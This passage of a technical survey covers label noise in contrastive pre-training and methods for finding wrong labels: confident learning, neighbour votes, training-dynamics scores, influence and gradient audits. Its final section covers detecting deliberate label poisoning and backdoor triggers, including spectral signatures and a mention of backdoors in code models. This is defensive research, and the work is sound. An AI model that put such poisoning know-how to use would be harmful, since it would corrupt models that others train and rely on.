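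- Within a subclass, the probabilities are nearly equal. They differ by a factor of at most $1+\delta$, with $\delta$ small.
- Two copies from different subclasses are at most $\xi$ times as likely to share an original as two copies from the same subclass, with $\xi$ small.

Under these assumptions, the matrix $F$ of all the training images' features has one large singular value for each subclass, and the remaining ones are small. The effect on the classifier follows from the formula for its predictions. Xue and colleagues train it with squared error and a penalty of strength $\beta$ on large weights, so its predictions on the training images are

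$$F\hat{W} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\beta}\, u_i u_i^{\top}\hat{Y},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ contains the noisy labels, and $\sigma_i$ and $u_i$ are the singular values of $F$ and their directions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the classifier keeps 91% of the part of the labels that lies along a direction with $\sigma_i^2 = 1$, but only 1% of the part along a direction with $\sigma_i^2 = 0.001$. The large directions separate one subclass from another. To fit a single mislabelled fire engine, the classifier would have to separate it from the other fire engines, and only the small directions do that.

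In the ideal case, where $\delta$ and $\xi$ are both zero, all fire engines have the same features. The classifier must give them all the same answer, which is their most common label. It therefore recovers every true label as long as the right label is the most common one in each subclass. For small $\delta$ and $\xi = 0$, Xue and colleagues prove that it does so if the noise rate $\epsilon$ satisfies

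$$\epsilon < \frac{1}{1+\frac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}}\,c_{\max}} - O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $n_{\max}$ and $n_{\min}$ are the sizes of the largest and smallest subclasses, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest share of any subclass's errors that goes to a single wrong class. Without the last term, the limit is 90% for ten classes with equally sized subclasses and symmetric noise. If all mislabelled trucks become automobiles, the limit falls to 50%. If the largest subclass is also three times the size of the smallest, it falls to 25%.

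The proof assumes an encoder that has reached the exact minimum of a particular contrastive loss, which real training only approaches, and it covers only the images in the training set. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on those images, measured against their true labels, closely followed test accuracy in their experiments, but they don't prove this. When subclasses overlap, the theory's upper limit on the error grows with the number of subclasses to the power 5/2, so going from 10 to 100 subclasses multiplies it by 316. Consistent with this, the classifier was less robust on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

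A dataset's overall noise rate is also informative only if the errors are spread evenly across subclasses. If blurry trucks form their own subclass and annotators label most of them as automobiles, the classifier learns the wrong label for that subclass.

### Fixed or fine-tuned

Fine-tuning exposes the encoder to the wrong labels. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, it reached high test accuracy early and took much longer to fit the wrong labels than a network with random starting weights. They attribute the delay to pre-training having shrunk the Jacobian's smaller singular values. But this delay doesn't prevent memorisation. In a 100-epoch test on CIFAR-100, Szczecina and colleagues found that the pre-trained network also began to overfit, although more slowly.

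They also compared the two approaches on satellite images, using DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained without labels. Raising the noise rate from 0 to 40% lowered a linear probe's score by 1.9 points and a fine-tuned network's by 3.8. The fine-tuned network started 2.3 points higher, so the two scored about the same at 40% noise.

Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) nevertheless conclude, in *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning*, that the best results require fine-tuning. They compared fixed and fine-tuned versions of Ghosh and Lan's SimCLR encoder, using six training methods designed for noisy labels. The table gives test accuracy for three of the twelve combinations of method and dataset. Generalized cross-entropy is a loss that limits the influence of labels to which the model gives a low probability. Co-learning treats disagreement between two branches of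 a network as a sign of a wrong label and requires the noise rate as an input. Gold loss correction estimates the transition matrix from a small set of clean labels.

| Dataset and method | Encoder | 0% noise | 20% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generalized cross-entropy | fixed | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| | fine-tuned | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
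| CIFAR-100, Co-learning | fixed | 65.8 | 65.0 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 73.7 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100, gold loss correction | fixed | 58.5 | 57.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 35.3 |
| | fine-tuned | 69.7 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The fine-tuned encoder is more accurate even with clean labels, so its advantage comes mainly from fitting the task better. It also loses more accuracy as noise rises, and in two of the three examples it ends up less accurate than the fixed encoder. Nodet and colleagues suggest that their single linear layer may be too simple for these datasets. A larger classifier on the fixed encoder might close the gap at low noise rates, but they did not test one.

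Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*, explain the crossover by splitting a classifier's error into two parts. Approximation error is what would remain if the model made the best possible use of clean labels. A fixed encoder makes it larger, because the classifier cannot improve the features. Estimation error comes from learning from a limited number of noisy labels. Their bound on estimation error grows with the variety of functions the model can represent, which is much greater when the encoder can change.

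For symmetric noise, the bound on estimation error is also inversely proportional to $1 - K\epsilon/(K-1)$, the factor by which the noise weakens the average training signal. With ten classes, this factor is 0.78 at 20% noise and 0.11 at 80%, so the bound is seven times larger at 80% noise. A fixed encoder therefore has the lower total bound once noise passes a threshold, which rises with the amount of training data.

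Cheng and colleagues compare upper bounds, not actual errors, so their theory explains why a crossover should exist but can't be used to predict where. For asymmetric noise, the bound has an additional bias term, and the theory doesn't show which approach is better. In Nodet and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning did better in all 24 comparisons with asymmetric noise at 20% or 40%.

Fine-tuning can therefore raise accuracy even when label errors affect the encoder, if the better fit helps more than the errors hurt. But these studies measure accuracy only on the task with the noisy labels. If a developer then shares the fine-tuned encoder, the label errors become pre-training noise for the next user.

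### When a crop loses the object

SimCLR's assumption that two crops of an image show the same thing can fail even without an attacker. In a photograph of a dog on a boat, one crop may contain only the boat while the other shows the dog, so the two form a false pair.

Jun Chen, Hong Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, call the probability that an altered copy has a different true class from its original the labelling error, $\alpha$. They prove a bound that relates the contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ to the loss $L_{\text{down}}$ of a simple downstream classifier, which compares an image's features with the average features of each class:

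$$L_{\text{down}} - L_{\text{con}} \le \sqrt{V} + \sqrt{V^-} + O\!\left(M^{-1/2}\right) - \log\frac{M}{K}.$$

$M$ is the number of negative examples and $K$ is the number of classes. $V$ measures how widely the features in correct pairs spread around their class average. $V^-$ measures how far one copy's features in a false pair lie from the average of the other copy's class. It is zero if cropping never changes the class.

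A matching lower bound subtracts the same two square roots. False pairs therefore widen the range of possible downstream losses in both directions, so a low contrastive loss is a less reliable sign of good features. Jun Chen and colleagues interpret this as harm to the downstream classifier, but a wider range does not by itself show that the loss increases.

A second bound supports their interpretation better. For a linear probe, the share of misclassified images is at most

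$$\frac{4\alpha}{\lambda} + 8\alpha,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the copies of different images are connected. It is higher when crops of different dogs look alike, as close-ups of fur do. Smaller crops therefore help by raising $\lambda$ and hurt by raising $\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the bound is 32% at a labelling error of 2%, and it exceeds 100% once the labelling error passes 6.25%. It adapts a 2021 result by HaoChen and colleagues, and the new part is the analysis of a remedy.

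As a remedy, Jun Chen and colleagues simplify each image before cropping it. They treat the image as a matrix of pixel values, compute its singular values and discard the smallest ones, which mostly removes fine detail. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, keeping 20 of the 32 singular values raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%, while keeping only 10 lowered it to 68.3%. With the best settings, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on both CIFAR-100 and the STL-10 image collection. Simplifying the images can also reduce $\lambda$, so they recommend combining it with weaker alterations, additional generated images and a moderate number of features, such as 512 or 1,024.

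These gains are weak evidence for the theory. Jun Chen and colleagues assume that discarding small singular values reduces the labelling error, but they infer this from accuracy and do not measure $\alpha$ directly. Removing fine detail seems unlikely to restore the dog to a crop that shows only the boat. The remedy may also add less to a well-trained encoder. The encoders Chen and colleagues used are far from the best available, since Nodet and colleagues reached about 91% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed SimCLR encoder.

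False pairs don't seem to be a serious problem in the experiments by Jun Chen and colleagues. When they limited crops to between 8% and 50% of the image, which should miss the object more often, accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 58.6% for ordinary random crops. But CIFAR pictures usually show one object that fills most of the frame, and crops of a busy street scene would probably produce more false pairs.

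### Poisoned images and poisoned downstream labels

If pre-training uses no labels, an attacker can't corrupt them, but can still add poisoned images to the training data, as in PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder. These images may be harder to catch than wrong labels because a reviewer has no label to compare with the picture. Unlabeled images are also cheap to collect, which encourages datasets too large for anyone to inspect.

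The FLIP experiment with a clean vision transformer showed that a fixed, clean encoder doesn't stop an attacker who controls the downstream labels either. The guarantee by Xue and colleagues would not rule this out, because it covers only the training images, and no training image in FLIP contains the trigger.

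## How are accidentally wrong labels found in a training set?

A wrong label usually conflicts with something measurable, such as a model's prediction, the labels of similar images, or the way the example changes the model's weights. Detectors use one of these conflicts to score every training label. Most of these scores work well early in training but become much less accurate once the model has memorised the labels, so when an audit is run can matter more than which score it uses.

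### Loss and margin

A high loss on a training example can indicate a wrong label, and this signal takes the least compute to obtain. Suppose a network gives a photograph labelled "automobile" a probability of 0.7 for "truck", 0.2 for "automobile" and 0.1 for all other classes together. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.6$, compared with 0.36 if the label were "truck". Another score, the margin, is the probability of the labelled class minus the highest probability among the other classes, which is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 here. Both scores require only the trained model and one pass through the data.

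Methods that flag labels to which a network assigns low probability may flag a correctly labelled truck photographed from directly above, because its label can get as low a probability as a wrong one. They also miss wrong labels that the network has memorised, because it predicts those labels confidently.

### Training dynamics

Area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2020, flags labels whose margin is low on average across checkpoints saved after each epoch. The margin is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. If the network memorises a wrong label in epoch 30, the 29 earlier negative margins still lower the average.

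Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, use the uncertainty of the prediction instead. They measure it by the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. During training, entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but it also stayed high for some difficult images with the right label. Their signed entropy integral (SEI) therefore adds up the entropy over all $T$ epochs with a sign:

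$$\text{SEI} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is $+1$ if the network predicts the given label in epoch $t$ and $-1$ if it predicts another class. A difficult truck may start with negative terms, but positive ones offset them once the network learns to recognise it. A mislabelled truck collects negative terms for most of the training run.

However, the score gives less weight to confident disagreement with a label, even though this should be stronger evidence of an error. With two classes, an epoch in which the network assigns a 60% probability to the label being wrong contributes −0.67, while one in which it assigns 99% contributes only −0.06. The score probably works because the networks' predictions for mislabelled images stay uncertain for a long time.

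To choose a cut-off, Li, Zheng and colleagues give some training images the label of an invented extra class, average the SEI of these images, and flag every label that scores lower. With $K$ real classes, they relabel a share of $1/(K+1)$, which is an eighth of the images in ISIC, a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes. With 10% wrong labels in ISIC, SEI reached an F1 score of 47.8, compared with 35.3 without the sign and 35.7 with the sign but only the final epoch. Summing over epochs therefore added 12.1 points, but it requires access to the training run, which someone who receives a finished model doesn't have.

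### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how often each true class receives each label, and uses the estimate to find the errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced it in *Confident Learning* (2019), and its software package, cleanlab, has made it a common standard of comparison. It works in four steps:

1. Split the training set into parts, often four or five. Train a model on all parts but one, predict the classes of the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. These are the out-of-sample probabilities.
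2. Set a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability of class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable of them. Count the example in a table, with its label as the row and this class as the column. Leave it out if no class reaches its threshold.
4. Rescale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The share of the total that lies off the diagonal is the estimated noise rate.

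The invented example below has eight photographs, two of them mislabelled.

| Photo | Label | True class | P(truck) | P(automobile) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck | truck | 0.9 | 0.1 | truck |
| 2 | truck | truck | 0.8 | 0.2 | truck |
| 3 | truck | truck | 0.7 | 0.3 | truck |
| 4 | truck | automobile | 0.2 | 0.8 | automobile |
| 5 | automobile | automobile | 0.1 | 0.9 | automobile |
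| 6 | automobile | automobile | 0.4 | 0.6 | automobile |
| 7 | automobile | automobile | 0.6 | 0.4 | left out |
| 8 | automobile | truck | 0.7 | 0.3 | truck |

The threshold for "truck" is the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which is 0.65. For "automobile" it is the average of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is 0.55. Photos 4 and 8 are off the diagonal, and both are mislabelled. The model rates photo 7 as more likely a truck, with a probability of 0.6, so simply comparing prediction and label would flag it. The thresholds prevent this, because 0.6 is below the 0.65 needed for "truck".

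| | Counted as truck | Counted as automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled truck | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled automobile | 1 | 2 |

The second row contains only three of the four photographs labelled "automobile", so step 4 multiplies it by 4/3, giving 1.33 and 2.67. The estimated noise rate is (1 + 1.33)/8, or 29%, while the true rate is 25%. The estimate is too high because the rescaling assumes that the omitted photograph is as likely to be mislabelled as the other three.

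Using out-of-sample probabilities keeps a model from memorising the label it is checking, but it doesn't help against an error that recurs throughout the dataset. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to one similar class. Confident learning then detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.69 on CIFAR-100, compared with more than 0.99 on both under 20% symmetric noise. The models learned the systematic error from the rest of the data and repeated it in their predictions.

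Confident learning does not always find the errors that people would pick. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two sets of errors on CIFAR-10 and found that they did not match. Better features help somewhat, as in the confident learning audits by Szczecina and colleagues.

### Agreement with nearest neighbours

If an encoder places similar images close together, the labels of an image's neighbours are evidence about its own label. SimiFeat, the method in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), uses a pretrained encoder, so it doesn't need to fit the noisy labels. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), which adapts SimiFeat to object detection data, describes two versions, both based on each image's ten nearest neighbours. SimiFeat-V flags a label that differs from the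 most common label among the neighbours. SimiFeat-R ranks labels by how well they match the neighbours' labels and sets a threshold for each class based on an estimate of how noisy that class is. SimiFeat-R did better in the original tests on CIFAR and Clothing1M.

The vote is reliable when errors are scattered, but less so when many share the same wrong label. Suppose 40% of all trucks are labelled "automobile", the errors are independent, and all ten neighbours of a truck are trucks. "Automobile" will then outvote "truck" about 17% of the time and tie with it another 20%. If the 40% were spread over nine classes, no single wrong label would come close to outvoting "truck". The vote often does worse on real errors than in this calculation, because they tend to cluster among similar images.

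Small changes to the rule also affect which images are flagged. Li and colleagues flagged an image when most of its ten neighbours had a different label. At 58% symmetric noise, this rule flagged 85% of the images, because even a correctly labelled image shares its label with only about four of its ten neighbours. SimiFeat-V would usually keep that correct label, because each wrong label is less common among the neighbours.

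### Mismatched captions

Captions are harder to audit than class names. Almost every caption is different, so there are no classes to set thresholds for and no neighbours with the same label. The remaining signal is the distance between the image's features and the text's features in a model such as CLIP. A photograph of a truck should be far from a caption about a beach. But a correct caption that gives only the place and the photographer may be just as far from its image, so a distance cut-off removes vague captions along with wrong ones.

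LEMoN, a detector from 2025, also uses neighbours: it compares each image-caption pair with similar pairs in CLIP's feature space. A caption is more suspect if similar images have quite different captions. DeFT, from 2024, learns a text prompt for each class and checks how well an image matches the prompt for its label, so it only works on datasets with classes.

Li, Zheng and colleagues compared both with other detectors on class labels. The table gives F1 scores on ISIC, where the errors were based on which classes a classifier confused, and on CIFAR-100N, where people made the errors. The first row gives the score for flagging every label.

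| Detector | ISIC, 10% wrong | ISIC, 50% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 18.2 | 66.7 | 57.3 |
| SEI | 47.8 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| AUM | 43.0 | 71.4 | 74.5 |
| Confident learning | 38.1 | 43.3 | 67.6 |
| SimiFeat | 38.5 | 46.2 | 79.2 |
| LEMoN | 30.6 | 67.1 | 78.4 |
| DeFT | 15.3 | 34.4 | 75.0 |

SimiFeat, LEMoN and DeFT do well on everyday pictures but poorly on skin lesions, presumably because their encoders were trained on few images of skin lesions. At 50% noise on ISIC, three of the six detectors score lower than flagging every label as wrong would. The errors in that test may also be less realistic than intended, because Li, Zheng and colleagues choose each wrong class with a softmax over the entries of a confusion matrix. If the entries are shares between 0 and 1, the noise is nearly symmetric. If they are counts, nearly all errors go to a single class.

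None of this measures how well LEMoN finds wrong free-text captions. Unlike a class name, a caption from the web has no small set of known alternatives.

### Outliers in feature space

A mislabelled image may also stand out because its features fit another class better than its own. Adaptive Label Error Detection (ALED), the method of Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, tests this for two classes at a time:

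1. It takes a network trained on the noisy labels, removes the classifier and computes the features of every training image.
2. It reduces the features to a few dimensions. One runs along the line between the two class averages, and the others are random.
3. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, using an estimator that limits the effect of extreme points, since some of these may be mislabelled.
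4. It repeats the last two steps with ten sets of random directions and averages the likelihoods. It flags an image if the other class is more than twice as likely as the labelled one.

Chaudhry and colleagues changed 5% of the labels in four medical image sets and tested two detection methods, ALED and confident learning. They measured recall, the share of wrong labels that a method flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. On chest X-rays, with a pre-trained DenseNet, ALED had a recall of 84.7% and a precision of 84.1%, while confident learning had a recall of 42.3% and a precision of 94.2%. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 images with 50 wrong labels, ALED would find about 42 of the errors and wrongly flag 8 correct labels. Confident learning would find about 21 and wrongly flag one or two. In a separate test with 10% wrong labels, removing the images ALED flagged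 and retraining cut test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning.

The comparison may understate how well confident learning works. Chaudhry and colleagues describe training one network on the mislabelled data and applying every method to it, and they don't mention out-of-sample predictions. If confident learning received predictions for images the network had trained on, the network's memorisation of wrong labels would explain many of the misses. Li and colleagues used separate models for each quarter of the data and obtained a recall of about 81% on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N.

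ALED's advantage also shrank when the networks started from random weights, probably because their features fit the Gaussian assumption less well. On a breast-ultrasound set with only 546 training images, ALED found 7.4% of the errors with the pre-trained DenseNet, while confident learning found none. For a dataset with ten classes, ALED has to compare each class separately against the rest, which multiplies the computation.

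### Influence and self-influence

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Giving the example a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the model's weights by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} g$, which lowers the example's own loss by $\epsilon$ times

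$$g^{\top} H^{-1} g .$$

This quantity is the example's self-influence. It is small for an ordinary truck, because the model learns the same prediction from thousands of other trucks, but large for a truck labelled "automobile", which the model can fit only by memorizing it.

Self-influence is hard to compute because it uses the Hessian, which has some 500 trillion entries for a ResNet-50 with about 23 million weights. Researchers therefore approximate the product $H^{-1}g$ without writing the matrix out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which deep networks don't have. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) tested how well influence estimates predict a network's outputs when it trains on a random half of its data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was between 0.43 and 0.50 on four image datasets.

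Even a rough estimate can be good enough to rank examples that may be mislabelled. Zhu and Cangelosi computed the self-influence of the original training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and judged 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They don't say how many of the 16 were mislabelled rather than ambiguous, and they didn't rank the same images by loss, so it is unclear whether using the Hessian justified the extra computation.

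### After the model has memorised its labels

Li and colleagues tested how memorisation affects these signals by fine-tuning a vision transformer (ViT-S) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T) for 40 epochs on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N. By the end, both networks predicted at least 99% of the wrong labels. The table gives the AUROC of several scores. Self-influence is computed here without the Hessian, and TracIn sums it over five checkpoints.

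| Score | What it reads | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | model after epoch 2 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| TracIn | five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| Loss | final model | 0.757 | 0.741 |
| Self-influence | final model | 0.747 | 0.733 |
| Neighbour vote | final model | 0.758 | 0.607 |
| Feature margin | final model | 0.843 | 0.794 |
| Label swap | final model | 0.965 | 0.954 |

The loss is an excellent signal of a wrong label after two epochs of training but a mediocre one after forty. Self-influence also becomes less useful, because the gradient shrinks with the loss. Features remain useful a little longer, but memorisation moves the features of a truck mislabelled as an automobile close to those of real automobiles, so its neighbours have the same label.

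The last row is the method that Li and colleagues propose in a preliminary, unreviewed manuscript. It uses the direction of the gradient, which remains when the gradient shrinks. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back from the loss. Memorising the label reduces the error signal almost to zero, but the pattern of the product still depends on what the image shows and which label it has.

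To isolate this pattern, Li and colleagues take the absolute value of every entry of the gradient $g_i(y)$ of image $i$ under label $y$, and divide by the total:

$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y) \rVert_1}.$$

They call $q_i(y)$ the gradient allocation. A gradient of (0.6, −0.1, 0.3) before memorisation and one of (0.006, −0.001, 0.003) afterwards both give the allocation (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). With $\mu_c$ as the average allocation of all images labelled $c$, the margin

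$$m_i(y) = \cos(q_i(y), \mu_y) - \max_{c \ne y} \cos(q_i(y), \mu_c)$$

measures how much better the image fits class $y$ than any other class. On CIFAR-10N, this margin alone separates wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96.

The label-swap audit adds a second comparison. It finds the other class $a_i$ whose average is closest to the image's allocation, computes the gradient again as if $a_i$ were the label, and flags the image if

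$$m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i).$$

A truck labelled "automobile" combines a truck's input with an automobile's error signal, so it fits neither class well. If it is relabelled "truck", the two parts match. The rule needs no threshold because it compares two values for the same image. It also gives a replacement label, which was the true class for 77 to 93% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10N.

The audit depends on layers inside the encoder. Across 11 noisy image datasets, its AUROC on the final ViT-S was 0.958 with the last four blocks, 0.932 with only the last block, and 0.654 with only the classifier head. This supports the idea that memorisation changes the final features more than earlier layers' activations.

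Judging by the first row of the table, someone who can retrain the model could more simply stop after two epochs and rank the images by loss. They could also use confident learning, which had an average AUROC of 0.969 over the same 11 datasets. The difference from the audit was not statistically significant. Confident learning took 23 minutes of computing, compared with 14 seconds for an audit of 5,000 images. The audit is most useful to someone who takes over a finished model together with its training data.

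It is much weaker on text, where its average AUROC was 0.72 across three language models fine-tuned on sentence and news classification. That was still better than the other scores computed from the final model. It also misses more errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N with the final ViT-S, it found 54% of the errors between distant classes, but only 28% of those within a group of related classes, such as two kinds of tree.

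The owner of sensitive data can run the audit without sharing the images. The auditor needs 24 numbers per image for ten classes, plus a few totals. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from these numbers, and its output was no closer to the originals than the average image of the class. The output still identified the right image among 1,000 candidates in 0.67% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance, so some information leaks.

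### From flags to a noise rate

The share of labels that a detector flags looks like an estimate of the noise rate, but its accuracy depends on the detector's errors. Suppose a dataset has $N$ labels, a share $\rho$ of which are wrong, and a detector has recall $R$ and precision $P$. It flags $R\rho N$ wrong labels. These make up a share $P$ of all its flags, so the total number of flags is $R\rho N/P$ and

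$$\text{flagged share} = \rho\,\frac{R}{P}.$$

On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, 40.2% of which are wrong, the label-swap audit of the final ViT-S has a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.97. It therefore flags about 30% of the labels (40.2% × 0.72/0.97). When recall is lower than precision, as here, the flagged share is a lower bound on the noise rate. Counting the labels that the same model doesn't predict would give an estimate of 0.6%.

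The formula can't correct the estimate in practice, since anyone who knew the recall would already know the noise rate. It also implies that the estimate can be accurate even when the flags are not. On the web labels of Food-101N, confident learning flagged 19.8% of a sample in which 19.2% were wrong. Its precision was only 0.46, which implies a recall of about 0.48. The estimate was still close because there were about as many false alarms as missed errors.

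Auditing early in training does not always give a better estimate of the share of wrong labels. After two epochs, the label-swap audit's estimates for CIFAR-10 were within 1.7 percentage points of the true share at every noise level. But on Food-101 with 40% symmetric noise, it flagged more than half of the labels at that stage, because the networks had not yet learned to recognize many of the 101 dishes.

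### Retraining without the flagged examples

Li and colleagues also removed the flagged images and retrained each network. Accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings (11 label sets, each with two networks), by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so the gain depends on which images are removed.

The average is high because of a few very noisy datasets. For ViT-S, the gain was 47 points on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, 1.7 points on the CIFAR-10N labels with 9% errors, and 1.9 points on Food-101N. Its median gain over 11 label sets was 6.8 points. The gains are also larger because the original networks trained well past their best test accuracy, until they had memorised the errors. A developer who stopped training earlier would gain less from the method.

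On the same 11 label sets, removing the images with the highest final loss raised ViT-S's average accuracy from 77.3% to 85.8%. Removing the images with label-swap flags instead raised it to 90.2%. Confident learning raised it to 90.3% but removed up to 2.8 times as many images. These results don't measure how much cleaning a pre-training set would improve the encoder's features for a new task.

### Rare and difficult examples

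Detectors can mistake unusual examples for mislabelled ones, and deleting them removes the data a model most needs to learn those cases. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, illustrate this with text messages, 90% of them legitimate and the rest spam. They labelled the messages with keyword rules and scored them with AUM. The five least trusted labels were all "spam", and three of them were correct.

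The low scores given to correct labels on rare examples have been attributed to poor calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. Calibration corrects the probabilities with a curve fitted on separate data. For a single two-class model, a rising curve keeps examples that share a label in the same order and changes only how the two groups rank against each other, which is where the bias against the rare class arises.

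Chibane and colleagues tested four detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, with linear classifiers as the base models. When they filtered out the examples with the least trusted labels, examples from the smaller classes were removed faster than the rest. Calibrating the detectors removed this difference. For all four detectors, calibration also significantly lowered the test loss of classifiers trained on the filtered data.

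Equal removal rates across classes do not prove that filtering is fair, because one class can have a larger share of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped in a set of 900 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, 90 legitimate messages get the label "spam" and 90 spam messages keep it. Half of the "spam" labels are then wrong, compared with about 1% of the "legitimate" labels, so a good detector should remove a larger share of the "spam" labels. The lower test loss is better evidence that calibration helps.

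The improvement requires some clean labels. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, calibration worsened results about as often as it improved them. Chibane and colleagues describe calibration as consistently beneficial however noisy the calibration set is, but their own comparison doesn't support this.

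Difficult images cause a similar problem even when the classes are balanced. After ViT-S had trained for two epochs on the original, clean labels of CIFAR-100, the label-swap audit flagged 65% of the images that the network misclassified and 3.6% of the others. Waiting until the network had learned these images reduced the false alarms from 9% of the dataset to 1%, but by then it would also have memorised any wrong labels.

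Difficult images also have many of the real errors. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Li and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen label per image. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with only 10% of the right labels. The audit of the final ViT-S detected 11 to 18% of the errors on these images and 39% of the errors on the rest, so filtering removed mostly errors on the easier images.

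Deleting correctly labeled examples can reduce accuracy on some classes with little effect on overall accuracy. On the clean labels of CIFAR-100, confident learning flagged 4.6% of a sample, which would be about 2,300 images in the full training set, and the label-swap audit flagged 1%. When Li and colleagues removed the examples flagged by the audit from clean datasets and retrained, overall accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points. But with 100 equally large classes, a 10-point drop in one class's accuracy would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

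## How is deliberate label poisoning detected, and does detection protect the model?

Defenders can find most deliberately flipped labels by comparing them with features from an encoder that never trained on those labels. Deleting the flagged images and retraining removed a label-only backdoor almost completely for one pair of classes and only partly for three other pairs. Older detectors search the features of a model trained on the poisoned data and must delete far more clean images for the same protection. The direct comparison between the two approaches comes from one preprint that used one dataset.

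### Spectral signatures

In a conventional backdoor attack, the poisoned images carry a trigger and a wrong label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network will amplify the trigger in its features, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. The poisoned images should then lie far from the rest of their class. The method works as follows:

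1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the features $h_i$ of all images with that label and subtract their average $\bar{h}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred features vary most, which is their top singular vector.
4. Give each image the score $((h_i - \bar{h})\cdot v)^2$.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in every class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrain from scratch.

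The third step finds the poison only if the poison determines the direction. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the images in a class are poisoned, and their average features differ from the clean average by $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole class is then

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds variance only along $\Delta$. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates them when $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\epsilon$. The distance this guarantee requires between the two averages grows as poison becomes rarer, from 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poison to 24.5σ when 1% is.

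In their CIFAR-10 tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. When they changed one pixel in photographs of cars and labelled them "cat", the largest singular value of the cat features rose from 1,017 to 1,884. In their ResNet tests, deleting the suspected images usually left fewer than ten poisoned ones, and after retraining, the attack's success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of its rate on a clean network. The same calculation on raw pixels did not reveal the poisoned images.

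The method deletes many clean images because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. Guarding against 250 poisoned images means deleting 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where every attack tested had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training examples poisoned.

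### Activation clustering

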